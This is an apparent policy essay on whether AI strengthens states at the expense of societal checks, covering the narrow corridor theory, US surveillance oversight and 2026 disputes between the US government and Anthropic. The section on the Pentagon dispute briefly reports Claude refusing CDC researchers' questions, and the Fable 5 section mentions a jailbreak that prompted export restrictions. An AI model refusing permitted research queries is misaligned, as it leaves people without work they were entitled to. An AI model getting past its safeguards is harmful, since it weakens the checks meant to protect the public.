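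Bullock and colleagues examine the risks inside government at three levels, starting with the individual official's decision. Many laws work tolerably because officials don't enforce them every time. In 2022 US regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do this, and police usually overlook it. If AI made monitoring cheap, governments could punish every small offence, even under laws that legislators never expected anyone to enforce strictly. Strict enforcement might create pressure to repeal bad laws, but people would suffer under them in the meantime.

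Better AI could also make enforcement fairer. An automated system at the US tax authority has audited many low-income families who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process. This has disproportionately affected Black single mothers. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of rich people as well. In Mann's terms, it could help a state that is strong against weaker groups become stronger against dominant ones.

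The second level is the organisation. A traditional agency divides its work among offices, each with its own officials and records. Bullock and colleagues suggest that one AI system could replace these offices, making copies of itself as needed. This system might be faster and more consistent, but anyone who controlled its instructions would control the whole agency. If several agencies shared a model, an error in it could affect them all at once.

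The third level is the democratic process. Researchers have begun to test language models as "digital twins" that predict how a particular citizen would vote. Bullock and colleagues think it could be reasonable to let a twin act for someone who lacks the time or knowledge to take part, if it represented that person's interests accurately in 99% of cases. But they worry about manipulation, missing information and the loss of dignity when people delegate their part in politics.

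Even 99% accuracy might not be enough. If ten million twins voted in a two-way election, about 100,000 would vote wrongly. Random errors would mostly cancel out, typically changing the margin by several hundred votes. But if the twins shared a bias and all the errors favoured one side, the margin would change by 200,000.

### The contest over what the state can see

AI could also help people hide from the state. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which governments use AI to make society easier to observe, while others use it to create complicated financial structures, secret methods of communication and false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than officials could follow. The shift from cash to digital payments has already helped both sides, making ordinary transactions easier to trace but giving criminals new ways to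 launder money through cryptocurrencies.

This race can do harm even if neither side wins. People with the most to hide will probably try hardest to hide it, and some can afford the best tools. A government could learn a lot about ordinary citizens and little about the few attackers it set out to find. It would then have gained power over society without much of the security meant to justify that power.

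Bullock and colleagues want privacy technology that lets officials learn one necessary fact without seeing the rest. For example, a system might analyse encrypted records without revealing them. They would also let the authorities break this protection in specific, well-defined circumstances. Like a search warrant, this exception depends on an independent body that can refuse permission.

Their other recommendations cover government, private companies and the public:

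- Governments should combine AI with human officials who keep responsibility for decisions, and should invest in research that explains how AI systems reach their results.
- Legislators should update the law for private uses of AI, including competition law where a few companies dominate the market.
- Public bodies should use AI for large-scale consultation, under democratic oversight and with safeguards against manipulation.
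- Policymakers should plan for several possible futures and test new institutions on a small scale before they need them.

These proposals are sensible but general. Most would improve or restrain the government, and only a few would give people more power of their own. Bullock and colleagues don't explain how to tell when a country is close to leaving the corridor, or which measure should come first if it is.

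### Asking language models to draw the map

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) tried to measure and plot the power of state and society over time in twelve countries, which Acemoglu and Robinson's book does not do. It used four AI models. For each decade, a model listed events and trends that had affected the power of state or society, then scored both from 0 to 10, using a fixed scale and the scores for earlier decades. The exercise cost about $15.

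The models placed most countries where the theory would put them. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout. Chile left it with the military coup of 1973 and moved back after its return to democracy in 1990. Iran became despotic after the 1979 revolution, as China did after 1949. Songhori had expected Zambia to be a "paper Leviathan", a state with formal institutions that can't enforce its authority. The models instead placed it in the corridor, and their output gave its multiparty democracy and peaceful transfers of power since 1991 as the reasons.

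The models agreed moderately well with one another about changes from one decade to the next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.68 for the state. For society, the paper gives 0.70 in its text and 0.66 in its results table. Agreement on the Indian state was only 0.16.

Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. Changes in the model's scores for society's power correlated positively with changes in V-Dem's in eleven of the twelve countries, though often weakly. For state power, the correlation was below 0.25 in eight countries and negative in three of those. Songhori attributes the low correlations to V-Dem's state measure, which records control over territory and hardly changes in established states. This is plausible, but the model's state scores still have little outside support.

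A more serious problem is that the models may have learned the answers in training. Songhori acknowledges that they had almost certainly seen V-Dem's data, and they had probably seen discussions of the book too. The scoring prompt also names the book. In a published example about Britain from 1829 to 1838, the model's list of events ends with a comment that Acemoglu and Robinson treat this period as movement within the corridor, and that comment then became part of the scoring prompt. Zambia is weak evidence that the models reached their own conclusions, because the label they departed from was one Songhori had assigned in advance.

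Songhori suggests testing the models on counterfactual histories, which they could not have memorised. Until someone does this, the map is mainly a quick summary of what people have already written about these countries, so it can't independently confirm the theory.

### Does the theory explain outcomes or only label them?

The theory has no independent measure of which countries are in the corridor, so it could become circular. If we put a country in the corridor because it turned out to be free and well governed, the corridor can't explain why it turned out that way. Acemoglu and Robinson call it "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the corridor, but they have no measurement from 1640 to prove it.

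They reply that their model makes predictions that could fail. State capacity should grow most where state and society start out fairly balanced. A country should find it harder to leave despotism the longer it has been despotic, so they expect China to have great difficulty becoming an inclusive state. If two countries have equally strong societies and face the same shock in favour of the state, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to become despotic. The theory is therefore testable in principle, but a fair test requires measuring the strength of both state and society before knowing the outcome.

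In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, Dixit (2021) praises its range of supporting examples but argues that Acemoglu and Robinson should also deal with examples that contradict their argument. Dixit would also break "state" and "society" down into smaller parts, because complex relationships exist within each as well as between them.

This second criticism matters especially for AI. A frontier developer resembles the rest of society in being private and able to resist the government, but its owners may want things that most citizens don't, and it may help the government monitor the public. Strengthening such a company could limit the president's power and still leave the public weaker. The model has only two players, so it can't represent an alliance between the government and AI companies against everyone else.

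### What if the state gets AI first?

Society might not have time to respond if the government adopts AI first. In the fourth row of the invented example, the state starts at 0.8 and society at 0.2, and society collapses. If society gained 0.2 at the same moment as the state, it would start at 0.4 and both sides would grow. But if that help arrived only after society had fallen to zero, society would soon shrink back to zero. So a check that would work at the start may fail if it comes later.

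Governments don't always adopt technology quickly. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear process for using the results. Such delays could give society time to catch up. But police and intelligence agencies may adopt technology faster than courts and legislatures do, so they could gain the ability to watch people before anyone else in the state has the expertise to check how they use it.

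AI could also make society's existing strength less useful if, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, it removed the need for workers. A union might keep all its members and still lose its ability to stop work at a factory or ministry. In the model, society would then need to be stronger than the state to have an even chance of winning. Better organisation alone might not make up the difference, so people would also need legal powers over the AI systems that replaced them.

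If this reasoning is right, new state powers and the checks on them should take effect on the same day. Before a police force could use AI to search private messages, for instance, a court would need the authority to shut the system down and experts who could examine it. Journalists and civil liberties groups would need enough access to find abuses that the court missed. Setting up these checks would delay the use of the tool unless the government had done so in advance, and the delay would be a serious drawback if an attack was imminent.

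## Whether a stronger state means weaker checks

Many people assume that checks make a state weaker, because a government that has to convince judges and legislators gets less done. If that were always true, a country could protect its people better from attackers only by protecting them less from their rulers. The theory of the narrow corridor implies instead that a state can grow stronger because society restrains it. The evidence supports each view on some points, but almost none of it involves AI.

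### Britain after 1688

The early Stuart kings of England found it hard to borrow because they treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London at 10% interest for one year. When the year was up he refused to repay the loan, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the crown's freedom to break its promises kept the crown poor. A king had some reason to protect his reputation, since he might want to borrow again. But a king who was losing a war might also lose his throne, so he valued money today more than good credit in ten years. Lenders knew this and wanted rules that would bind him even when he was desperate.

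Parliament gained the means to enforce such rules after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William III and Mary II replaced James II:

- The crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lend.
- The king could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him.
- Parliament set aside the revenue from particular new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan.
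- From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans. If the government had missed an interest payment, the Bank would have had to stop paying out, which would have made it hard for the government to use the rest of the money.

In return, Parliament voted enough taxes to put the government on a sound footing, and William could fight a major war against France.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest rate |
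|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1 million (2 to 3% of national output) | 6 to 30%, for small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million (about 40%) | 6 to 8%, for long-term loans |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million (about 100%) | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3% (1739) |

Economic historians have disputed this account. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, which borrows the original paper's title, find that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. *1688 and all that* argues that the Revolution had no obvious direct effect on property rights, and suggests that the pressure of war drove the financial and administrative changes that followed. Other critics say that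 the most important reforms came gradually before the Revolution. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) answers them by pointing to constitutional reforms other than those North and Weingast emphasised.

The critics have a good case on interest rates. The government was still paying 14% in early 1694, five years after the Revolution, and North and Weingast themselves warn that their figures come from mixed sources and only indicate trends. But whatever made the government's debt grow, the new constraints didn't prevent it. Under a king who needed Parliament's consent, the debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years and paid for a war against the strongest power in Europe.

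This is less reassuring about surveillance than about borrowing. A government has to earn lenders' trust because they can refuse to lend, but it may not need people's consent to read their messages. North and Weingast also attribute Parliament's not abusing its new position, as the kings had abused theirs, partly to the state's weakness. The central machinery for enforcing the king's will had been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. A state with AI police and automated records would already have such machinery, and anyone who took over the government could use it.

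### Are democracies better run?

In *Democracy and State Capacity*, Bäck and Hadenius (2008) followed many countries over time to see how democracy affects the quality of their administration, and found a J-shaped relationship. More democracy went with a weaker administration in very undemocratic countries, made no difference in the middle of the range, and went with a much stronger administration in highly democratic ones.

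Their explanation is that officials need supervision. A dictator can sometimes discipline them from above, and in a full democracy voters and newspapers can expose bad ones from below. A country that is only starting to democratise may lose the dictator's control before the public can supervise officials itself.

*Does Democracy Produce Quality of Government?* (Charron and Lapuente, 2010) reviews other studies that found similar patterns. They describe the relationship between democracy and quality of government as U-shaped, J-shaped or S-shaped, depending on the data and the statistical method. In all of them, government works best in strong democracies and worst in partly democratic countries, with strongly authoritarian states in between. Charron and Lapuente argue that wealth decides whether democracy helps. Poor voters need help now, so their leaders gain little from building a civil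 service that will take ten years to show results. Once a country is richer, voters care more about the long term and elected leaders have more reason to build one.

Some scholars conclude that a country should build a strong state before introducing democracy. Wang and Xu (2018), in *Awakening Leviathan*, challenge this advice with global data on how democracy affects state capacity. The order still matters to people who worry about AI, because a government might also propose strengthening the state first and adding checks later in an emergency.

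These studies are limited as evidence about AI. Rich countries tend to be both democratic and well run, and statistical controls can't fully separate the effects of wealth from those of democracy. Most of the studies also measure administration, such as the quality of the civil service, rather than the ability to coerce people, which Fortin-Rittberger (2014) treats as a separate kind of strength in *Exploring the relationship between infrastructural and coercive state capacity*. A country may have an excellent tax office without being good at finding terrorists.

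The most important limit is that Bäck and Hadenius asked whether democracy strengthens the state, which it seems to do in established democracies. People who fear an AI-equipped government worry about the reverse, that a sudden gain in state power will weaken democracy. A country that has benefited from checks for a century could still lose them after its government acquires a new tool.

### Preparedness and trust during COVID-19

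The pandemic was a more direct test of how well governments handle a disaster. Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries from 1 January 2020 to 30 September 2021. They adjusted for differences such as the age of the population, then checked which features of a country were associated with better results.

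Before the pandemic, experts had scored countries on their laboratories, plans and ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. These scores were unrelated to either outcome. Measures of health-care capacity also didn't help to predict good results. Countries with less corruption had fewer infections, as did countries where people trusted the government and, above all, one another.

Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many infections greater trust could have prevented, if trust really did reduce them. Denmark stood at about the 75th percentile for trust. If every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world might have had 12.9% fewer infections (plausible range 5.7 to 17.8%). If every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust between people, it might have had 40.3% fewer (24.3 to 51.4%).

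Trust may stand in for something else, such as equality or a history of competent government, but later studies had similar results. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared a group of mainly advanced countries and found lower death rates where trust was higher. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies. His best models explained nearly half of the variation in deaths. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found lower mortality where social trust had been higher. Since the surveys came before the pandemic, a good response to the virus can't have produced the trust they measured.

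This evidence doesn't show that state capacity is useless. Casey found that hospital beds mattered in the first phase of the pandemic, and a preparedness score may have been a poor measure of what governments could do. Trust in a government is also different from checks on it. People can trust a government more than it deserves, and survey answers from a dictatorship may reflect fear. Checks help only if they give people good reason to trust the government.

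The findings matter most for dangers that governments can't handle without the public's help. An engineered virus is one, because stopping its spread requires people to get tested, stay at home and accept a vaccine. If intrusive surveillance made people less willing to do these things, it might help the state catch an attacker but make the virus harder to contain. Responding to a cyberattack on a hospital depends much less on public cooperation, so we can learn little about it from the pandemic.

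### American surveillance after 2001

Intelligence agencies can do much of their work without public cooperation, so surveillance is a harder test of whether checks survive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeatedly approved the program from 2006, usually after hearing only the government's side. The public learned about it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order to the press.

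The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the program. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks had proposed this small federal agency, which reviews whether security programs respect privacy and civil liberties. In 2014 the Board concluded that the bulk collection was illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes. It also reported finding no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

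The checks eventually worked, but only after more than a decade and a leak. The Board could not stop the program itself. It could only investigate, publish its findings and hope that Congress would act.

A second program, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, has a longer record. Passed in 2008, it let agencies require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. When those foreigners exchanged messages with Americans, the Americans' messages went into the same database, which FBI agents could search.

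The surveillance court found tens of thousands of improper searches in 2017 and 2018, according to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*. Citing a court ruling, Macon (2026) reports more than 278,000 FBI searches in a single year in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, but doesn't say how many broke the rules. Civil liberties groups quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* say officials used the program to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

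Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the FBI's searches for information on Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises these figures from the Board's staff, who also found that the FBI followed the latest rules 98.5% of the time. But the staff worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. This suggests that rules can change how a security agency behaves, though they may also hinder its work.

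The numbers may leave out some searches, though. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law required. It still approved the program for another year, as WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says searches made this way were neither audited nor included in the annual count. The Justice Department has since decided to treat the filters as separate searches and record them. The government missed its own 13 September deadline for publishing the ruling, so outsiders can't tell how many searches went uncounted.

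### A watchdog without a quorum

The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It had four members in January 2025, when the White House told the three Democrats to resign or lose their jobs. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) warned that weakening such bodies could strengthen calls to end the surveillance program.

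Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records that a district judge ruled the firings unlawful on 21 May 2025 and ordered the government to reinstate them. On 1 July an appeals court suspended the order, reasoning that presidents can generally dismiss such officers unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

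The Supreme Court then changed the law the case depended on. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that this keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor, Restores President’s Power to Remove Officers*, 2026). The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that President Trump had improperly tried to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, so some officials still have protection.

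Roberts's argument works best for officials who carry out the president's policies, because voters can hold one person responsible for the results. It is weaker for people who investigate the president's agencies, since the president can dismiss them before voters hear what they found. LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer told an appeals panel in November 2026 that Congress had meant the Board to be independent, citing its decision to move the Board out of the Executive Office of the President and delete a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

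The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still publishes reports. A policy adopted in October 2024, when the Board still had a quorum, lets staff release them as long as one member remains, and Williams has defended this as a way to continue substantial work. In April 2026 the Board released a staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says that the report largely praised the program and that civil liberties groups doubted the report's validity. The staff may well have been right, but their approval carries less weight when the president has removed every Board member who belonged to the other party.

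The Board was fragile before 2025. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes an earlier loss of its quorum and notes that appointments had also stalled under Presidents Bush and Obama. There is no evidence that surveillance powers caused the firings. A president could have dismissed the members even if his agencies conducted no surveillance. The firings are better evidence that a check is weak when the person it restrains can remove its members.

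The government lost a surveillance power, Section 702, because too few senators trusted the administration. By June 2026, Senate leaders were close to agreeing on a long extension. According to the AP (2026), the deal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security background, as acting director of national intelligence. Senators from both parties cited his role in criminal referrals against officials whom Trump wanted to punish. Seven Republicans joined nearly all Democrats to block the extension, and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

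This resembles the Stuarts' trouble with their lenders. Many of the senators who refused Pulte thought the program was valuable but wouldn't give it to someone they expected to misuse it. A president with a more credible nominee and a working oversight board would probably have kept the power.

The lapse has had little practical effect so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, after which the government will generally need a separate order for each target. Collection can continue until March 2027. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the number of communications collected had not declined substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The government wants Congress to restore the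 law, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not decided by mid-November whether to add it to the annual defence bill.

### Can anyone restrain an executive in an emergency?

Posner and Vermeule, who doubted Higgs's ratchet, would expect little from Congress or the courts in a real emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that only the executive has the information, staff and speed to respond to a crisis. In their view, legislators can't write detailed rules for an event they didn't foresee, so they hand over authority in broad terms, as Congress did within days of the 2001 attacks. Judges know less than the officials whose decisions they review and don't want to be blamed for a second attack, so they defer or wait until the danger has passed.

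They think this is mostly as it should be. They argue that a reasonably competent government will already have adopted the measures that improve security without reducing liberty. Any further security then requires giving up some liberty, and the executive is best placed to decide how much. They also think that people in rich democracies exaggerate the danger of dictatorship. They see politics as the restraint on a modern president. He needs public support and will have to face an election, so he has reasons to prove his good faith, for example by appointing people from the other party or letting an independent panel examine his actions.

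History includes clear exceptions. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills. The former Justice Department lawyer Jack Goldsmith argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that courts, Congress, journalists and government inspectors restrained the presidency after 2001 more than in any earlier war. In a 2012 review of *The Executive Unbound*, the law professor Richard Pildes objected that law and politics are hard to separate, since a president often suffers politically because people believe he broke the law.

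The lapse of Section 702 fits parts of both accounts. Congress refused the president a security power, which Posner and Vermeule's theory makes unlikely. But distrust of one appointee was decisive, so politics explains much of the refusal, and nobody was facing an immediate attack. Senators Cotton and Grassley had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

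The law's design mattered as well. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to repeal a permanent power over a president's veto. A power with an expiry date ends unless both chambers vote to renew it, so either one can end it by doing nothing. An expiry date therefore gives a legislature leverage even if the legislature is slow and poorly informed, as Posner and Vermeule say.

Their argument is strongest when officials must act quickly. Truman's case took about two months, but an AI-assisted intrusion can succeed within hours, so no court could approve each step of the response. That supports letting officials act first under rules a legislature has written in advance, but it doesn't support letting them keep the power a year later without anyone else's consent. The political restraints that Posner and Vermeule rely on would also be weaker if AI made rulers less dependent on the public,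 as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Two risks over fifty years

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether checks hold. Suppose a country faces a 1% risk each year of a catastrophe caused by a private group, and a 0.1% risk of falling under a lasting tyranny. If the yearly risks are *p* and *q*, the chance of avoiding both for 50 years is

((1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*))^50

which comes to about 58%. The other rows show what a stronger state might do to these risks. All the numbers are invented.

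| Case | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of tyranny | Avoids both for 50 years | Catastrophe comes first | Tyranny comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State stays as it is | 1% | 0.1% | 58% | 39% | 4% |
| Stronger state, checks mostly hold | 0.2% | 0.5% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| Stronger state, checks fail more often | 0.2% | 1.5% | 42% | 7% | 51% |
| Stronger state, stricter checks that slow it down | 0.4% | 0.2% | 74% | 17% | 9% |

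(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The stronger state in the second row is safer than no change, even though it makes tyranny five times as likely each year. The state in the third row is just as good at stopping attackers, but the country would have been safer without the new powers. With the catastrophe risk at 0.2% a year, the new powers make the country safer only if the tyranny risk stays below about 0.9% a year.

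The last row shows that checks can be worth having even if they weaken the state. Here they double the risk of catastrophe compared with the second row, because officials sometimes have to wait for permission. The country still does better overall, since the risk of tyranny falls by more than the risk of catastrophe rises.

The calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. If a lasting tyranny were more than about 1.7 times as bad as a catastrophe, the second row would be worse than leaving the state alone. If a catastrophe were more than about 1.5 times as bad as a lasting tyranny, even the third row would be better than leaving the state alone. People who expect dictatorships to end eventually, as many have, will lean towards the stronger state, while those who think AI could make a dictatorship permanent will lean against it.

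It also assumes that the risks are independent and stay the same for 50 years. But a catastrophe might help a tyrant take power, or a tyrant might cause one. The danger from private groups might also be temporary. Suppose better defences cut it to 0.3% a year after the first decade, without any new state powers. The chance of avoiding both outcomes then rises from 58% to 76%. If the same defences cut the catastrophe risk in the second row by the same proportion, to 0.06%, the chance in that row would rise only to 74%, because the country would still face the higher risk of tyranny every year. In that case, a stronger state would be worth having only if it could give up its powers once the danger had passed.

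## How the US government used its power over AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government excluded one AI developer from military work, ordered the same developer to deny foreigners access to its newest models, and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. None of these actions used a law written for AI. We can compare them by the legal authority officials used, whether they published their reasons, who could review the decision, and what followed.

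### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control. But Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

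In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to obey the law could still allow some of that surveillance.

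The department replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. The argument is serious because commanders, unlike company executives, answer to an elected president. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that private companies don't make military decisions. He still refused to supply Claude for the two uses, but offered to help the department move to another vendor.

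On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

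The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, set out the written case afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination a day later. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

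Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The first, passed in 2010 and known as section 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

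### Opposite rulings on the same facts

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled against the government on most of the claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

Lin also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the 2010 law. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it had no access to a model after the department deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim. The remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo blamed largely on the company's statements to the press. The law also did not authorise a boycott by contractors. Lin left the department free to choose another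 supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

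The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin had given the same incidents little weight. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

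The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without meaning any harm, because the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

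The department had also skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. The court called any error harmless because Anthropic had since raised its objections with the department and the decision had not changed, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That reasoning makes the right to a hearing much weaker, since an official who has already announced a decision has a reason to defend it.

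The two rulings conflict only in part, because they covered different measures. The D.C. Circuit decided only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, which is fairly close to a customer's ordinary right to buy elsewhere. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that covered contractors' private business. But the courts disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that the government had not shown it would have taken such broad measures without the public criticism.

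On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stands in the meantime, and on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

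Anthropic had told Lin that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The injunction prevented much of this, and on 19 November the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small contractor might not have survived long enough to win. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once to create legal risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

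The dispute also bears on Davidson and colleagues' proposal for military AI that refuses illegal orders. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, not for a system that would obey any order. Still, it treated the possibility of Claude refusing a task as a security risk, and the D.C. Circuit found this reasonable. Unless the law requires AI that can refuse military orders, developers will be less willing to build it if they could lose their government contracts for doing so.

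### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and it was offline by the evening of Friday 12 June. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a conversation with the former State Department and White House official Chris McGuire, describes what was known a few days later. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, reportedly prompted the letter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently called the administration about the jailbreak the day before. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and McGuire said he didn't know Jassy's motive.

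The bureau used an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export without creating a rule for everyone. The letter covered people abroad and foreign nationals inside the United States, since export law can treat giving those foreign nationals access as an export. Anthropic could not easily tell which of its users were American, and the restriction presumably applied to some of its own employees. It therefore withdrew the model for everyone, along with Mythos 5.

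The government may have had good reason to act quickly, because if the jailbreak gave people access to advanced hacking abilities, many attacks could have happened during the weeks spent waiting for a hearing. But the reported terms of the order did not fit that danger well. Export law works by restricting foreigners, whatever the problem is, so the terms stopped a Canadian from using Fable 5 even to write a letter but did not forbid an American criminal from using the jailbreak. Anthropic shut the model down for Americans and foreigners alike, which the order did not require.

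McGuire also found it inconsistent that the administration wasn't enforcing the controls on exporting AI models that it had inherited from President Biden, and he said loopholes still allowed China to buy the chips used to train such models. He supported regulating powerful AI and credited the administration with recognising the need, but he complained that companies had no clear statement of what they could and couldn't do.

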